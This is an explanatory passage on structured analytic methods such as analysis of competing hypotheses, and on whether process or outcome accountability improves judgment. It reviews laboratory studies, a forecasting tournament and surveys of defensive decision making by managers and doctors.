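# Accountability and Blame Avoidance as Reasons for Using Structured Analytic Methods

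## What are structured analytic methods, and what does it mean to answer for a process or for an outcome?

Structured analytic methods are written, step-by-step procedures for reaching a judgment when the evidence is incomplete. Intelligence analysts use them to assess what foreign governments intend, and doctors, engineers and officials use similar guidelines, checklists and risk assessments. Most of these procedures leave a record, such as a form, table or file, that someone else can read later. The record matters because people in these jobs are accountable, meaning they expect to have to justify their judgments to someone who can reward or punish them. Practitioners and researchers disagree about how much the methods improve judgment rather than just protect the people who follow them.

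In an invented case, an intelligence analyst has to say whether a foreign government will test a nuclear weapon in the next six months. Her agency recommends a matrix for questions like this, so she writes three hypotheses across the top of a page and four items of evidence down the side, and marks which evidence fits which hypothesis. She concludes that a test is unlikely. Four months later the government carries one out. The legislature sets up an inquiry, and its members ask to see the matrix.

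The inquiry needs the matrix to judge whether she approached the question properly, but not to find out whether she was right.

### The techniques

Her matrix is one of what American intelligence agencies call structured analytic techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes them as ways of making analysis conscious and transparent, so that biases that go unchallenged in intuitive work are less likely to cause errors. Some of the techniques bring assumptions and arguments into the open, some challenge the prevailing view, and others help a group imagine outcomes it had not considered.

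In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions that guide their reading of the evidence and question each one. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the favoured conclusion, whether or not they believe the counter-argument. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* traces the name to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an *advocatus diaboli* to argue against candidates for sainthood. In red teaming, a separate group does the challenging. The US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, which trains red teams, defines red teaming in its *Red Teaming Handbook v7* as an independent capability for exploring alternatives to a commander's plans, including from the adversary's point of view. Soldiers also use the term more narrowly to mean playing the enemy.

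The matrix comes from analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which rates each piece of evidence against each of several hypotheses. Richards Heuer invented ACH. He wrote articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 and later collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). He complained that analysts usually pick the answer they already suspect, look for support, and stop once they find plenty. Much of that support would fit other answers equally well.

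The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps. The analyst gathers hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. She builds a matrix of the hypotheses and evidence, then removes items that do not help tell the hypotheses apart. She draws a tentative conclusion by looking for evidence against each hypothesis, and checks how much that conclusion depends on a few items. Finally, she reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, not only the most likely one, and names future events that would change her mind.

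### A worked matrix

Here is the invented analyst's page, with C for consistent and I for inconsistent.

| Evidence | H1: no test planned | H2: test planned, preparations in the open | H3: test planned, preparations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: satellite images show no new work at the test site | C | I | C |
| E2: the prime minister says the country will act in its own interest | C | C | C |
| E3: the ruling party's manifesto promised a test | I | C | C |
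| E4: assumption that the government will not risk economic sanctions | C | I | I |
| Items inconsistent with the hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 1 |

She fills in the matrix row by row, judging how well each item fits each hypothesis. The prime minister's remark (E2) fits all three, so it cannot help her choose between them. In Heuer's term, it lacks diagnosticity. He compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but can learn little about which illness it is. She can take E2 out of the matrix and keep it on a separate list of things she considered.

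Then she counts the I's in each column. By Heuer's rule, the hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. H2 has two, so it ranks below H1 and H3, which have one each.

Heuer intended the matrix as an aid, so the tie leaves the decision to her. She dismisses the manifesto as campaign talk, gives a lot of weight to the fear of sanctions, and reports that a test is unlikely. If she had done the sensitivity step properly, she would have tried the matrix without E4, the fear of sanctions. Nothing would then have counted against H3, while the manifesto would still have counted against H1. Her conclusion therefore depends on her assumption that the foreign cabinet fears sanctions, which no source had reported to her.

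Heuer also suggests a numerical version, in which each cell holds the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. Suppose she puts the chance of seeing no new work at the site at 0.95 if no test is planned, 0.10 if preparations are in the open and 0.80 if they are hidden. The images then strongly favour H1 over H2, by 9.5 to 1, but barely favour H1 over H3, by about 1.2 to 1.

This example is based on India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that the analysts treated an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one, and that ACH would have made them ask whether they could expect to see evidence of a test that India was trying to conceal. He may well be right, but he made the argument after the tests, when the right hypothesis was easy to name. The invented analyst had written down the possibility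 of concealment and still got it wrong.

### Answering for a process, for a result, or for both

"Accountability" covers many arrangements. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) define it by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. In the invented case, the analyst answers to an inquiry, perhaps for the missed test and perhaps for her method, under whatever analytic standards her agency had issued, and her career may suffer. If any of these were different, she might behave differently. For instance, if she knows beforehand what her audience believes, she may change what she says without changing what she thinks.

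Under process accountability, evaluators judge people on how they reached a decision, whatever its result. Tetlock and Mellers's example is Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in June 2007. An analyst who turned out to be wrong could still have met seven of its eight standards, such as describing the reliability of sources, separating intelligence from assumptions, and including alternative analysis where appropriate. The eighth is to make accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

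Under outcome accountability, evaluators judge only the result, regardless of how people reached it. The food company H. J. Heinz once gave its division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. Earnings rose, partly because managers changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, which harmed the company as a whole. Tetlock and Mellers expect that managers of analysts could similarly inflate an accuracy score by adding easy questions to those their analysts forecast.

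Hybrid accountability judges people on both process and outcome. One example is risk-adjusted return on capital, a set of guidelines that Charles Sanford introduced at the American bank Bankers Trust in the mid-1970s. Traders there had strong incentives to make money, but only within limits on the risks they took with the firm's capital. A trader who made too much money by exceeding those limits could be fired.

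A simple model from economics makes the difference between these systems more exact. Let the value of an analyst's work be *y = a + e*, where *a* is her effort and *e* is noise that she cannot control. Let her pay be *w = s + by*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the rate at which she earns a bonus for results. In the model, process accountability means *b* = 0. When *b* is above zero, luck affects her pay, and doubling *b* doubles what a piece of bad luck costs her. So the noisier the world, the more a cautious analyst will prefer a system that judges her on process. The government's interest is less clear. It wants to pay for skill rather than luck, but in a noisy world it also has more reason to pass responsibility for mistakes down to the agencies, and the agencies have more reason to pass it down to the analysts.

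### Motive, effect and later use

In the model, the analyst has a self-protective reason to like procedures, but the model doesn't cover whether the procedures work. Arguments about structured techniques often mix up three questions that are better kept separate: why a person or an agency adopts a procedure, whether it leads to better judgments than they would have made without it, and how people use the record after something has gone wrong.

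Motives for using structured methods are usually mixed, and the manuals openly acknowledge this. Heuer recommends ACH particularly for controversial issues, when analysts "want to leave an audit trail". The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) teaches analysts to write down their checks on each source to improve their thinking, so that recent reports do not crowd out earlier doubts. Its foreword adds that structured techniques also help analysts meet new standards for evaluating their products.

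Even if analysts used a structured method purely to protect themselves, its effect would not necessarily be bad. A driver who wears a seat belt only to avoid a fine is just as safe in a crash as one who wears it out of caution. Protection might even be what improves an analyst's judgment. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report a suggestion from experimental psychologists that people judge better when they feel "socially safe" behind a defensible procedure, because fear of a bad result makes their thinking rigid. On this account, an analyst who knows that a careful matrix will protect her is freer to include an unwelcome hypothesis. Laboratory experiments give the idea some support, though their conditions only loosely resemble those of a working agency.

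An agency's good motive for adopting a technique also doesn't show that the technique works. Heuer and Randolph Pherson argued that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to reduce it. That is a sensible reason to try a technique, but the technique may still not work. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. They also warned that the techniques are unlikely to help once they become box-checking exercises.

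Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between an analyst's ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and her warning threshold, the amount of evidence she requires before she raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but produces more false alarms, and it does not improve her ability to tell the cases apart. Heuer notes that analysts who use ACH commonly give more weight to the alternatives and become less sure of what they thought they knew. If that only makes them warn more often, an agency will miss fewer surprises but get more false alarms, and it may wrongly credit the matrix with improving its analysts' judgment.

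At the inquiry, people can use the same sheet of paper for different purposes. The analyst's lawyer can point out that she considered concealment and followed the agency's method, while a hostile member of the inquiry can note that concealment tied for first place and that her report played it down. Someone more interested in the next assessment than in this one can ask where else the agency is relying on the fear of sanctions.

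Inquiries judge analysts on process. The commission that examined American intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction concluded, in a passage that RAND quotes, that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". But people who read the record after a failure already know the outcome. According to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, such critics overrate how well they would have done and underrate the difficulties the analysts faced.

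None of these readings can establish whether the matrix improved the analyst's judgment. That would require comparing her, over many questions, with similar analysts who worked without it. However, the way the record may be used later can affect the analysis itself, because an analyst who expects an inquiry may fill in the matrix with the inquiry in mind and put effort into looking rigorous that she could have put into studying the foreign government.

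### The two claims

Advocates of the techniques believe that following a procedure disciplines thought. Heuer says that ACH cannot guarantee a correct answer, but that it does "guarantee an appropriate process of analysis" and improves the odds of a correct one. UFMCS makes a stronger claim, calling good decision processes "essential to good outcomes". On this view the record is a useful by-product, because colleagues who disagree can find the exact cell of the matrix where their judgements differ.

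The opposing claim is that procedure mainly protects reputations. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) draw on sociological work to describe how this happens. Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, then for seeing one that was not there, and the agency learns to shield itself with bureaucracies that symbolise its commitment to shared values and "accomplish little else". Advocates of outcome accountability express the same worry about "Potemkin-village facades", a reference to the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

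Both claims could be true of one agency, or of one analyst in different weeks. Which one people believe seems to depend partly on whom they trust. Tetlock and Mellers observe that critics of big companies tend to dismiss corporate equal-opportunity procedures as a facade and demand numerical goals, while critics of public schools tend to dismiss teachers' procedures in much the same way and demand test scores. Opinions about intelligence analysis probably follow a similar pattern, so measurements of what the techniques do deserve more weight than the testimony of admirers and sceptics.

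## Does having to justify a process make judgments more accurate?

Having to justify a process sometimes makes judgments more accurate, but by less than the early experiments suggested. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1970s, usually by asking students to judge something and warning some of them that they will have to explain themselves. Nearly all of these studies tested accountability alone, without a matrix or checklist, so they do not settle whether structured techniques make analysis more accurate.

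### When accountable people think harder

By the late 1990s, studies had found that accountability sometimes weakened a bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made the bias worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people become more careful and self-critical mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, care more about how people reach a view than which view they reach, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason for asking.

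*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, explains the model of human motives behind these conditions. The model assumes that people want approval and want to get it with as little mental work as possible. Someone who knows what her boss thinks can win approval with little effort by agreeing. Someone who doesn't know has to prepare for a range of objections, so she looks for the weak points in her own argument before anyone else does. Someone who has already committed herself has little to gain from fresh thinking and puts her effort into defending what she said.

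Tetlock tested parts of this model in the early 1980s. He asked participants to take positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew their audience's views shifted their positions towards those views, while those who did not know weighed more considerations against each other in their private notes. In another experiment, accountable participants gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew before seeing any evidence that they would be held accountable. By this logic, an unexpected inquiry cannot have improved the analysis it examines, and it gives the analyst a reason to defend the original conclusion. Fox and Staw studied managers' decisions in a business simulation and found that people persisted most with a failing course of action when their jobs were insecure and their audience was sceptical.

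Working professionals may find it harder than students to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, because they usually know what their superiors want to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a 1999 simulation in which staff from several advertising agencies held a mock meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was socially acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

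### Sunk costs and probabilities

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more, partly because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the first sum. In 1992 Simonson and Staw compared several ways of reducing this tendency. Participants who expected to answer for how they decided committed fewer additional resources to the failing course than those who expected to answer for the result. Simonson and Staw called process accountability a "potent deescalation technique", and the finding became a standard piece of evidence for it.

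The study has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, as a failure. They kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could and did not find its effects, so they ran another experiment with an even stronger accountability manipulation. Escalation of commitment, the habit that accountability was meant to reduce, is also less certain than it once looked. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for Staw's 1976 experiment on how personal responsibility affects people's commitment to a failing choice.

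Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge other people's attitudes and attach probabilities to their answers. In one experiment, process accountability improved calibration, meaning that, for example, answers rated 70 per cent likely came closer to being right 70 per cent of the time. In another, it improved discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that turn out to be true. Overall accuracy did not improve in either experiment.

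The process-accountable participants also made more use of irrelevant information, which weakens the case that having to explain a judgment helps analysts recognize relevant evidence. An analyst who expects questions may prefer to show that she considered everything, including items like the prime minister's remark in the invented matrix. Tetlock and Boettger found a similar effect, though Sluga notes that other studies of it have produced conflicting results.

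Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suspected that stress explained why people who answered for outcomes did worse. Telling someone only that she must be right, they wrote in the same paper that made the "socially safe" argument, is a little like shouting at a batter to get a hit. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity*, a 2025 field study of nurses, still cites research linking outcome accountability to stress and lower performance when results lie outside people's control. But some twenty years after Siegel-Jacobs and Yates proposed the stress explanation, Sluga could find only one experiment comparing process and outcome accountability that had measured stress, and stress levels were about the same in both groups.

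### Telephones and poisonous insects

The best laboratory evidence for process accountability comes from *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011). Participants predicted the popularity of phones that differed in features such as colour and shape. After each prediction, they saw the phone's actual popularity, so they could learn as they went. Some knew they would have to justify how one could work out a phone's popularity and would be judged only on the quality of their argument, while others knew they would be judged only on their accuracy.

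The results depended on how the features combined. In an invented example, a red phone is three points more popular than a blue one, and a large phone is two points more popular than a small one, whatever their other features. Participants can learn what each feature is worth and add the values up. de Langhe and colleagues call this an elemental task. In a configural task, red might add three points to a large phone but take three away from a small one. Studying colour alone doesn't help there, because the gains and losses cancel out, and participants may do better by remembering similar phones and guessing from those.

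In three studies, people who answered for their process judged elemental tasks more accurately than people who answered for results. In configural tasks the advantage disappeared. The explanation that de Langhe and colleagues give is that process accountability makes people better at working out rules and applying them, but does nothing for memory. (Patil and colleagues describe outcome accountability as improving performance on the configural tasks, which goes further than the original paper's summary of its findings.)

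Sluga repeated the elemental version as faithfully as possible, with participants from the same pool and materials that one of the original researchers had checked. Process accountability again led to more accurate judgments, but the effect was about half the original size, and the data were compatible with both the original result and no effect. The process-accountable participants learned somewhat more about which features mattered. Sluga also tried a version in which two of the four features were unrelated to popularity, and found no sign that these features changed the effect of accountability.

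These experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so they could not show whether either was better than no accountability. In 2017 psychologists in Berlin and Basel reported two experiments that included people who did not have to justify anything. Participants estimated the toxicity of cartoon insects from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The effects of these features were multiplied together for 144 participants and added together for another 110. Each person practised on 250 trials. In the justification group, the computer interrupted 20 of these trials without warning and asked participants to explain their estimate so that a stranger could reach the same one.

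The explanations made no difference to accuracy or to the strategies people used. When participants later judged insects they had not seen before, the results from the multiplication task were about five and a half times more likely if justification had no effect than if it had one. For the additive task, where justification should have helped, the results were about eleven times more likely if it had no benefit than if it had one. People were slightly less confident immediately after explaining themselves, and the quality of their explanations had little relation to how well they did.

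This is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, but the test was mild. Explaining 20 of 250 judgments to an anonymous stranger is not much like facing a committee. The experimenters also paid everyone for accuracy on every trial, so even the comparison group had a reason to try hard. To reconcile their results with the telephone study, they suggested that outcome accountability may make people's judgments worse, so that process accountability looks good by comparison without improving anything.

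Patil and colleagues raise another doubt about the older comparisons. Experimenters often promised process-accountable participants an interview about how they had decided, which may have made them feel like valued contributors, while outcome-accountable participants often got only a bonus for being right. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability might therefore come from respectful treatment. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, an experiment on screening job applicants, gives this some support. People who answered for results rated their sense of being trusted at 4.76 on average, compared with 5.06 for people with no accountability, though the difference appeared with only one of the two pools of applicants. People who had to answer for whether they ignored applicants' identities gave nearly the same rating as those with no accountability, 4.99. Both forms of accountability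 prevented discrimination against women and African Americans, but answering for results also produced a bias against white men.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Questions about insects and telephones have right answers that the experimenter knows in advance, whereas intelligence analysts face questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Most of these experiments also lasted a single session. A team that included Tetlock and Mellers therefore ran a much longer experiment inside a forecasting competition sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It lasted from August 2014 to June 2015 and involved 1,850 people. Most were American men, and 94 per cent of participants had completed four years of higher education.

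The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015 or North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could change their forecasts until a question closed. Some worked alone and others in teams of thirteen. In the main experiment, everyone first took a 90-minute online course that taught them, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened before, revise forecasts as news came in, and review their past mistakes.

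The team then randomly assigned people to three forms of accountability. The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy. The process group was accountable only for the quality of its forecasting process, and the team assured its members that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

Process was difficult to measure. Each forecaster in the process and hybrid groups received a monthly score between 0 and 100, half of it based on behaviour. The team chose four habits that were associated with accuracy in the three previous seasons: making more forecasts per question, putting more links in justifications, opening more news stories on the site and writing more analytic comments. Forecasters knew roughly how this half of the score worked but not which habits counted.

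The other half came from trained forecasters who were not competing with the writers. They read the justifications without the names or probabilities and rated them from one to five on how useful they were and how insightfully the writers applied the course. An average of about eleven people rated each justification. Few organisations could measure the quality of their own procedures this carefully.

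Accuracy was simpler to measure, because the team used the Brier score. It squares the difference between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if not), then adds the squares. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one.

Suppose the analyst from the invented case gives a nuclear test a 20 per cent probability and no test 80 per cent. Lower scores are better. If the test takes place, she scores (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. If it does not, she scores (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A colleague who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5 whatever happens. If the analyst gives 20 per cent on ten such questions and the event occurs in two, she averages (2 × 1.28 + 8 × 0.08) ÷ 10 = 0.32, which is better than her colleague's score. An inquiry into either of the two misses would still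 find that she had called the event unlikely.

The Brier score also penalises hedging. If an analyst believes the chance of a test is *p* but reports *q*, her expected score is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If she believes the chance is 30 per cent and reports 30, her expected score is 0.42. Reporting 50 per cent so that nobody can say she was wrong raises it to 0.50, and declaring a test impossible raises it to 0.60.

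The team averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The process group scored .33, the hybrid group .30 and the outcome group .28. These gaps are real but modest. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave about 59 per cent to the correct answer would score .33, and one who always gave it about 63 per cent would score .28. When the team scored individuals instead of the averaged forecasts, the process group's disadvantage shrank to .018. On another measure of accuracy, which did not square the errors, individuals in the process and outcome groups did not differ reliably. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group.

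The team expected process accountability to improve accuracy more at first, while people were still learning the task, and outcome accountability to improve it more later. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but, as predicted, the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the methods from the course more often were also more accurate. It is therefore puzzling that the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. One plausible explanation is that habits such as adding links are signs of diligence, and an organisation that rewards these habits gets more of them without getting much more diligence. The researchers preferred a different explanation, that people who are accountable for results are freer to find out by trial and error what works. Their data do not rule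 out either explanation.

Process accountability helped other people. Raters could revise their own forecasts after reading a justification, and they did so after 10.6 per cent of readings when the writer was in the process group, 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. Revisions made the reader more accurate 85 per cent of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group the writer belonged to. Per thousand readings, that is about 90 useful revisions for the process group and about 70 for the outcome group. Analysts write reports to inform other people's decisions, so an agency might reasonably accept slightly worse forecasts in return for reasoning that colleagues can use.

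### How far to trust the tournament

The team acknowledged that they tried only one version of process accountability. It gave people sensible guidelines and let them decide which ones suited each question. A strict checklist might have done worse, and more detailed feedback on applying each guideline might have done better.

The groups also received different feedback. Outcome forecasters received accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters could see how each question turned out, but did not get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The outcome group's growing lead might therefore be partly due to better information about its own mistakes, not only to the kind of accountability it faced. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, and its members individually kept pace with the outcome group, as would be expected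 if feedback mattered.

The comparison with people who faced no accountability is weaker evidence still. They scored .41, against .28 for the outcome group, a gap more than twice as large as the one between the outcome and process groups. But the team did not randomly assign people between this control group and the main experiment. It recruited the control forecasters through press coverage of earlier seasons, applied fewer entry requirements, put them on a separate website and gave them neither training nor feedback. Outcome-accountable forecasters without the training scored .27, about the same as those with it, so the training probably does not explain the gap, but the recruitment and the missing feedback still could. The finding that training made little difference is also somewhat at odds with the team's own earlier evidence that it improves accuracy.

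The tournament also may not closely resemble an analyst's job. Its forecasters answered dozens of questions with clear answers and short deadlines, which are excellent conditions for learning from results. An analyst responsible for warning of a nuclear test may see only one in a career, and an accuracy score based on a single event would be mostly noise.

### Which tasks gain and which suffer

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) tried to explain these mixed results by task complexity. In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, they pooled nine experiments, including the tournament and the telephone study, and found almost no overall difference between the two kinds of accountability. When they divided the experiments by complexity, process accountability was better by 0.96 standard deviations in the three simple tasks, and outcome accountability was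 better by 0.48 in the six complex ones.

These effects would be large and useful if they held up, but there are several reasons to doubt them. Sharon and colleagues classed the telephone task as complex, although de Langhe and colleagues found their process advantage in the version they considered simple. Sharon and colleagues also rated thinking up ideas for a new product as the simplest task. The nine results varied far more than chance would explain, even within each half. Yet the margin of error around the overall result is about what 1,080 participants would give if every experiment had measured the same effect. Sharon and colleagues also list the same participant numbers, 207 and 215, for the tournament and for an unrelated decision simulation, which looks like a copying error, and their rows add up to 1,362 people, although they give the total as 1,080.

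Process accountability seems to help when a sound procedure exists, people can put it into words, and they would otherwise apply it carelessly. These conditions may matter more than the task's complexity. The additive telephone task meets them, though Sluga's weaker result suggests the benefit is small. Judging job interviews probably meets them too. Brtek and Motowidlo found that people who had to justify their procedure paid closer attention when judging interviews.

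Having to justify a process seems to do little for accuracy when people judge by remembering similar cases, as in the configural tasks, or when they already have a good reason to be careful. Both conditions were present in the insect experiments, where exemplar memory worked best for most people in the multiplication task and participants were paid for accuracy throughout.

Sometimes having to give reasons makes people perform worse. Slaughter, Bagger and Li found that process accountability made people more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option to a list makes a similar but better option look more attractive. The inferior option gives people an easy reason for choosing the better one. According to Sluga, Eskenazi found that process accountability also hurt performance, compared with no accountability, on puzzles that ask for a single word linking several others.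 People often solve such puzzles suddenly, so they may have no steps to report. Sluga also had preliminary evidence that people held accountable for outcomes adapted faster to settings where the best strategy is to ignore most of the information. Someone who relied on one fact out of four could find that hard to justify to an examiner, even if it worked.

The most serious danger for organisations is a bad procedure. Tetlock, Mellers and Patil asked participants to predict how job applicants would perform, sometimes on work that called for abstract thinking and sometimes on work that called for orderliness. Participants accountable for outcomes judged better than those accountable for process when the process standard was specific and did not suit the task. Laboratory experimenters usually avoid this problem because they leave participants to guess what a good process looks like, which also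 meets Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown. Agencies, hospitals and companies tend to write the process down, so their staff know what the audience wants to see and may supply it without much further thought.

Process accountability does not always lead to conformity. Surveys of two groups of employees (361 and 438 people) and a laboratory experiment with another 211 people found that it encouraged people to explore new ways of working. Much probably depends on whether managers treat a written procedure as a starting point or as the whole job. If they treat it as the whole job, Patil and colleagues expect people to fall back on standard practice even when it works badly, because following it protects them politically whatever the result.

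## How often do doctors and managers choose the defensible option over the one they think best?

People make a defensive decision when they pass over the option they believe is best for their organisation or client and choose a second-best one to protect themselves (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018). For example, an employee might follow standard practice because nobody can blame her for it, even though she thinks something else would work better. In surveys, most managers and nearly all doctors in high-risk specialties admit to making defensive decisions. Studies that measure what doctors actually do find a smaller effect, around 5 per cent of hospital inpatient spending.

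A decision is defensive only if the person believes another option is better. A manager who picks the safe supplier because she thinks it is the better one may be wrong, but she is not deciding defensively. In *Defensive decision making*, Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021) give a typical case in which a manager hires a member of the team over a much better qualified outsider to avoid a quarrel.

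Defensive decisions often look cautious, but some are reckless. Before the financial crisis of 2008, quite a few analysts understood that their institutions were holding toxic securities. Selling would have helped their employers, but the analysts held on along with everyone else, because anyone who sold early while prices kept rising would have taken the blame alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a manager can choose between two projects. Project A has an 80 per cent chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 80 to her organisation on average. Project B is certain to yield 60. An organisation that makes many such choices should choose A. But if A fails, the manager expects to lose the equivalent of 150 in reputation and career prospects. She subtracts 20 per cent of that, or 30, from A's average value, which makes A worth only 50 to her, so she chooses B.

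Suppose the organisation keeps a record of how managers decide and goes easier on failures that followed a sound process, so that her loss falls to 50. A is now worth 80 − 10 = 70 to her, and she chooses it. The tipping point is a loss of 100, because 80 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

Adding a project C shows how self-protection can increase risk. Every rival firm is choosing C, which yields 100 with probability 0.65. C fails more often than A, but nobody blames a manager for failing when rival firms fail too.

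| Project | Average value to the organisation | Value to the manager if blame costs her 150 | Value to the manager if blame costs her 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 80 per cent chance of 100 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| B: a sure 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C: 65 per cent chance of 100, the crowd's choice | 65 | 65 | 65 |

She now picks the riskiest project when she has a lot to lose, but goes back to A when she has less to lose. So protecting a manager can improve her decisions as well as distort them. The example assumes that she values her organisation's gains as if they were her own, which many managers do not. It also assumes that the record protects her when she chooses A. If the written procedure had recommended B, having to document her choice would have given her another reason to pick B.

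Consultants can provide similar protection. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who have already made up their minds, hire a consulting firm to back the plan, and blame the firm if the plan fails. They present this as a familiar practice but do not measure how common it is. They think the organisation would do better to save the fee and have managers stand up for their own decisions.

Whether the fee is wasted depends on what the manager would have done without the consultant. Suppose the only options are A and B, and a consultant charges 4 and cuts the manager's loss from 150 to 50. A is then worth 66 to her, so she chooses it, and the organisation gets 76 instead of 60. But a manager who feared a loss of only 80 would have chosen A anyway, since it was worth 64 to her. She would still hire the consultant to raise that to 66, and the organisation would have spent 4 without changing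 the decision. An auditor who sees only the invoice cannot tell whether the consultant changed the manager's choice. Officials can get similar protection from blame without paying a fee by following set rules, a habit that the political scientist Christopher Hood calls protocolization.

### What managers admit

Artinger and colleagues asked managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The 950 who took part reported an average of 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent reported at least five. The managers' rank made little difference.

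Most of the examples managers gave did not involve lawyers. Thirty-five per cent were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 per cent were about giving in to pressure from superiors. One respondent kept a senior manager despite being fairly sure that this would damage the team. Sixteen months later, parts of the service had stalled and team members were looking for other jobs. Managers mentioned politics more often when explaining defensive decisions in general than when describing actual cases, and those whose work was directly influenced by local politicians did not report more defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some respondents were using politics as a scapegoat.

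The survey also asked how each manager's team treats failure, for instance whether its first reaction to an error is to look for the person responsible. Managers whose teams treated failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between managers. A single survey cannot show which causes which, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge, and people who decide defensively may also be inclined to see their colleagues as unforgiving. Marx-Fleck and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 153 people twice. Defensive decisions were less common among people who felt safe taking personal risks in their team, and more common among those who feared for their jobs.

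Artinger and colleagues conclude that organisations should reward the quality of the decision process rather than the outcome, which the decision maker cannot control. That may be good advice, and it fits the worked example, but their survey did not test it. They asked how teams react to errors, not whether managers were held accountable for their process or their results.

The researchers believe their figures are, if anything, too low. Each manager was asked to forward the emailed invitation to subordinates, and those who expected embarrassing answers may not have done so. The researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 of the administration's roughly 20,000 managers received it. People also tend to under-report behaviour they are not proud of.

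However, the survey's wording may have inflated the figure. The question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent in organisations, and it asked about decisions with a "defensive component", which is a weaker test than choosing the second-best option. Raters judged that 88 of the 386 people who offered an example gave one that had nothing to do with defensive decisions, so some respondents probably also counted decisions that were not defensive. The figure of one decision in four is therefore a rough estimate from a self-selected group in one administration.

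There is less evidence about what officials do than about what they admit. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis looked for such evidence in Italy. They studied the insurance that officials can buy against personal liability, and compared the timing of public works tenders with how actively the Court of Auditors intervened.

### What doctors admit, and what it costs

Researchers have studied defensive decisions most in medicine. In May 2003, Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties at high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 824 doctors (65 per cent) replied, and 93 per cent of them said they practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43 per cent had used imaging that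 the patient did not clinically need. Forty-two per cent of respondents had restricted their practice in the previous three years to avoid risk, for instance by giving up trauma surgery or turning away people who seemed likely to sue.

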